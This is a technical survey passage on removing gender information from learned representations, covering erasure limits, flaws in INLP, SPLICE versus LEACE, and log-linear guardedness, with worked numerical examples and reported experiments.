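### How much information perfect removal can keep

Someone who publishes vectors may not know what tasks others will use them for. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore measures the cost of removal by how much information about the original vector survives. It makes these assumptions:

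- X has finitely many possible values, as it does for a fixed vocabulary of word vectors.
- Each value occurs in only one group, so X determines Z.
- The eraser sees X but does not receive Z separately.
- X has more possible values than Z has groups.

If the erased vector X′ is independent of Z, then

$$I(X;X')\;\le\;H(X\mid Z)\;=\;H(X)-H(Z)$$

The inequality is the same limit as in Simai and colleagues' theorem about autoencoders, and the equality holds because X determines Z. Perfect removal must therefore lose at least H(Z), which is at most one bit for a binary attribute. A set of 1,024 equally common vectors carries 10 bits, so up to 9 could survive. An eraser that exceeds the limit reveals at least one bit about Z for each extra bit it keeps about X.

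An eraser can reach the limit when the groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling. Suppose women use words 1 and 2 equally often and men use words 3 and 4 equally often. The eraser can send words 1 and 3 to one output and words 2 and 4 to another. Each output is then equally common among women and men, and one of the original two bits survives.

The paper's authors hypothesise that matching distributions are essential for reaching the limit. They are necessary if the eraser always gives the same output for the same input, but not if it can randomise. Suppose men instead use word 3 90% of the time and word 4 10% of the time. The eraser can use three outputs:

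| Word | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (women, 50%) | always | never | never |
| 2 (women, 50%) | never | 80% | 20% |
| 3 (men, 90%) | 5/9 | 4/9 | never |
| 4 (men, 10%) | never | never | always |

Both genders produce A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 40% and 10%, so gender cannot be inferred from the output. Someone who knows the person's gender can still work out the exact word from the output, so the eraser reaches the limit, which is 0.73 bits when there are as many women as men. The paper's method for unequal distributions also randomises, but it maps every group to one common distribution, often one of the groups' own. Using the women's distribution here would keep only 0.55 bits.

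As with Simai and colleagues' theorem, reaching the limit does not guarantee that the surviving information is useful. When all the words in each group are equally common, even a random one-to-one matching between the groups reaches the limit, although it may pair nursing words used by women with surgical words used by men.

The method also requires knowing each group's distribution. On artificial data with matching distributions, it removed the attribute completely and reached the limit. On GloVe word vectors and GPT-4 text embeddings, where the researchers had to estimate the distributions, removal was incomplete, though the method still leaked less than FaRM and KRaM and preserved a similar amount of information about the original vectors.

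### When a trained classifier chooses what to delete

These limits apply to the best possible eraser. Kumar and colleagues argue that erasers guided by a trained classifier do unnecessary damage, because the classifier does not isolate the attribute even under ideal conditions. Suppose the representation has one coordinate for gender, g, and another for profession, p:

| Group | Gender g | Profession p | p after one round of INLP | p after mean projection |
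|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Female surgeons | 3 | −1 | −2 | −1.48 |
| Male nurses | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1.48 |
| Male surgeons | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.80 |

The sign of g alone identifies gender perfectly, but female nurses and male surgeons are only 1 unit from the boundary. The sign of g + p also identifies gender perfectly, and every group is 1.41 units from its boundary. A classifier trained to maximize this distance, called the margin, therefore uses profession as well as gender.

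INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which mixes the two coordinates. Gender previously had no effect on a classifier that uses only p, but this classifier now scores female nurses lower than male nurses and can't distinguish female nurses from male surgeons. A second round would delete everything that remains. Kumar and colleagues prove that INLP's gender classifier uses p whenever profession helps to predict gender for the points nearest the boundary.

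One experiment on real data used task classifiers that did not rely on the attribute, because all their training examples had the same value of it. Removing the attribute should have left these classifiers unchanged. But when the task and the attribute were correlated, INLP reduced accuracy to chance at detecting whether one sentence contradicts another, and to below 60% on two tasks with tweets. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem, since on artificial text the classifier then relied on the attribute more than it had before removal. Gradient reversal also made classifiers that had ignored the attribute start using it.

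The proofs assume maximum-margin training, though the experiments do not. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every removal method based on a trained classifier will fail in similar ways.

Mean projection, SAL and LEACE compute the directions they delete from the cross-covariance matrix, not from a trained classifier, so the margin has no effect. In the example, with equal numbers of women and men and the same base rates as before, the group means differ by (3.4, 0.6). Deleting that direction leaves nurses and surgeons on opposite sides of zero (last column).

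This answers only part of the objection. Female and male nurses still end up with different scores, because the difference in means includes a profession component of 0.6. That component comes from the correlation between gender and profession, and it would be zero in this example if half of the women and half of the men were nurses.

### Keeping the covariance with the task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces SPLICE, which adds a constraint to LEACE to protect the task. With Σ_XZ and Σ_XY for the covariances of X with the attribute and the task label, the projection must satisfy

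$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$$

The first constraint gives linear guardedness, and the second preserves every covariance between X and Y. Among the projections that satisfy both, SPLICE chooses the one that changes the vectors least. For centred vectors, it is

$$P=\Sigma^{1/2}\,V\,(U^{\top}V)^{-1}\,U^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

After whitening, the columns of U span everything perpendicular to the attribute's directions. The columns of V span the task's directions, plus everything perpendicular to both the task and the attribute. If a whitened direction belongs to both the task and the attribute, no projection can satisfy the constraints, because it would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

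In the earlier two-coordinate example for LEACE, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1, and gender covaries equally with both. Suppose profession covaries only with the first coordinate. SPLICE moves each point (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, 0), whereas LEACE moves it to (0.8(x₁ − x₂), −0.2(x₁ − x₂)). SPLICE keeps the covariance with profession exactly, but its mean squared change is 2.0, compared with 1.6 for LEACE.

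Both outputs depend only on x₁ − x₂. A new linear classifier can rescale that number, so it makes the same predictions from either output. The SPLICE paper proves more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, refitting the last layer without a penalty on its weights gives identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. SPLICE deletes the same directions as LEACE and mean projection, so it preserves no more linear information about the task than they do.

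The methods can give different results if the refit penalizes large weights. In the example, a classifier needs weights about 21% larger after LEACE than after SPLICE to produce the score x₁ − x₂, so the penalty restricts it more after LEACE. The results can also differ if nobody refits the later layer, as is usual with language models.

One experiment used a penalized refit to recognise professors from biographies, and gradually strengthened the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data. On test data without the correlation, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE and SAL grew as the training correlation increased, both overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy.

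The second kind of experiment edited the last layer of Llama language models without refitting. The prompts mentioned professions, and the aim was to remove gender stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but preserve facts, such as waitresses being women. The researchers estimated how much a one-unit increase in a stereotype score or a factual score multiplied the odds of the model continuing with "he" instead of "she". All three methods reduced the stereotype factor from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no effect. The factual factors were:

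| Model | No removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept the largest factual effect in every model, but it raised that effect by more than half in two models and lowered it by 29% in the third. So preserving a covariance does not keep a model's behaviour unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of when the second constraint helps, and that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

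### Low leakage without fair predictions

RLACE hid gender in fine-tuned BERT from linear attackers but hardly changed the TPR gap. Another version of the paper by Ravfogel and colleagues shows the same pattern with different figures. The last column is the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women:

| Fine-tuned BERT | Attacker on gender | TPR gap (points) | Correlation with share of women |
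|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 85.4% | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| RLACE, one dimension | 53.6% | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| Gradient reversal, linear classifier | 99.4% | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Gradient reversal, larger classifier | 98.0% | 2.4 | 0.71 |

RLACE and gradient reversal with the larger classifier gave similar fairness results, although gender was nearly unpredictable after RLACE and almost perfectly predictable after gradient reversal. An attacker's accuracy measures what someone could extract from a representation, but a task classifier may not use that information. For the same reason, Kumar and colleagues argue against treating leakage as proof that removal has failed. They suggest measuring accuracy on people who go against the correlation, such as male nurses, and comparing it with the accuracy of a classifier that never learned the correlation.

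Linear guardedness and equal treatment within professions can also conflict. Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. Suppose also that some coordinate of the representation averages n for nurses and s for surgeons, with no difference between women and men in the same profession. Its average is then 0.6n + 0.4s for women and 0.3n + 0.7s for men. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, which is possible only if n = s. If n = s for every coordinate, no linear classifier can predict profession better than by guessing. A linearly guarded representation that lets a linear classifier do better must therefore have different averages for women and men within at least one profession. These differences don't necessarily produce a TPR gap, but they explain why removing gender over the whole population may not close one.

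### Recovering gender from a later classifier's labels

Linear guardedness also does not ensure that a later classifier's labels hide an attribute such as gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove a guarantee for tasks with two labels, but it requires a different form of guardedness, against linear classifiers that output one of two fixed probabilities depending on which side of a boundary a point lies. If these classifiers can extract less than a small amount of information ε about gender, then the labels from a binary linear classifier also reveal less than ε. This holds because any rule that guesses gender from such a label is itself a classifier of this kind.

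Ordinary linear guardedness isn't enough for this theorem. The four clusters, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are linearly guarded, but the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 still selects half of the women and no men. A classifier that assigns a probability of 0.75 to "woman" on that side of the boundary and to "man" on the other has a cross-entropy of 0.56, below the 0.69 of guessing, so the clusters fail the theorem's condition.

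Ravfogel and colleagues also give a guarantee based on accuracy. If women and men are equally common and no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy, any binary linear classifier gives a positive label to women and men at rates that differ by at most four percentage points. This holds even when gender is unbalanced within professions. But the guarantee limits only this difference, the demographic-parity gap, so the gap in true positive rates (TPR) can still be large.

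With four labels, a softmax classifier can recover gender from the four clusters perfectly. Give label k the score θₖᵀx, with weights

$$\theta_1=\alpha(1,1),\quad \theta_2=\alpha(-1,1),\quad \theta_3=\alpha(-1,-1),\quad \theta_4=\alpha(1,-1)$$

For a woman at (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the classifier predicts label 1, with a probability of 99.5% when α = 3. Likewise, it predicts label 3 for the other women and label 2 or 4 for men.

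Each score averages zero for both women and men, as linear guardedness requires. Gender information becomes available when the classifier picks the largest score, which is a nonlinear step. Earlier work, including the INLP paper, had assumed that a linear final layer couldn't recover a linearly erased attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any data that lines or planes divide into single-gender regions.

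One experiment tested binary and multiclass classifiers on biographies after RLACE had removed gender from their frozen BERT vectors. For 15 pairs of professions, binary profession classifiers revealed little about gender. Binary classifiers trained specifically to reveal gender recovered somewhat more, which shows that RLACE's protection was imperfect on new data. Classifiers trained the same way but with four to eight labels recovered gender almost perfectly. Those labels did not have to predict profession, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary profession classifier would reveal as much.
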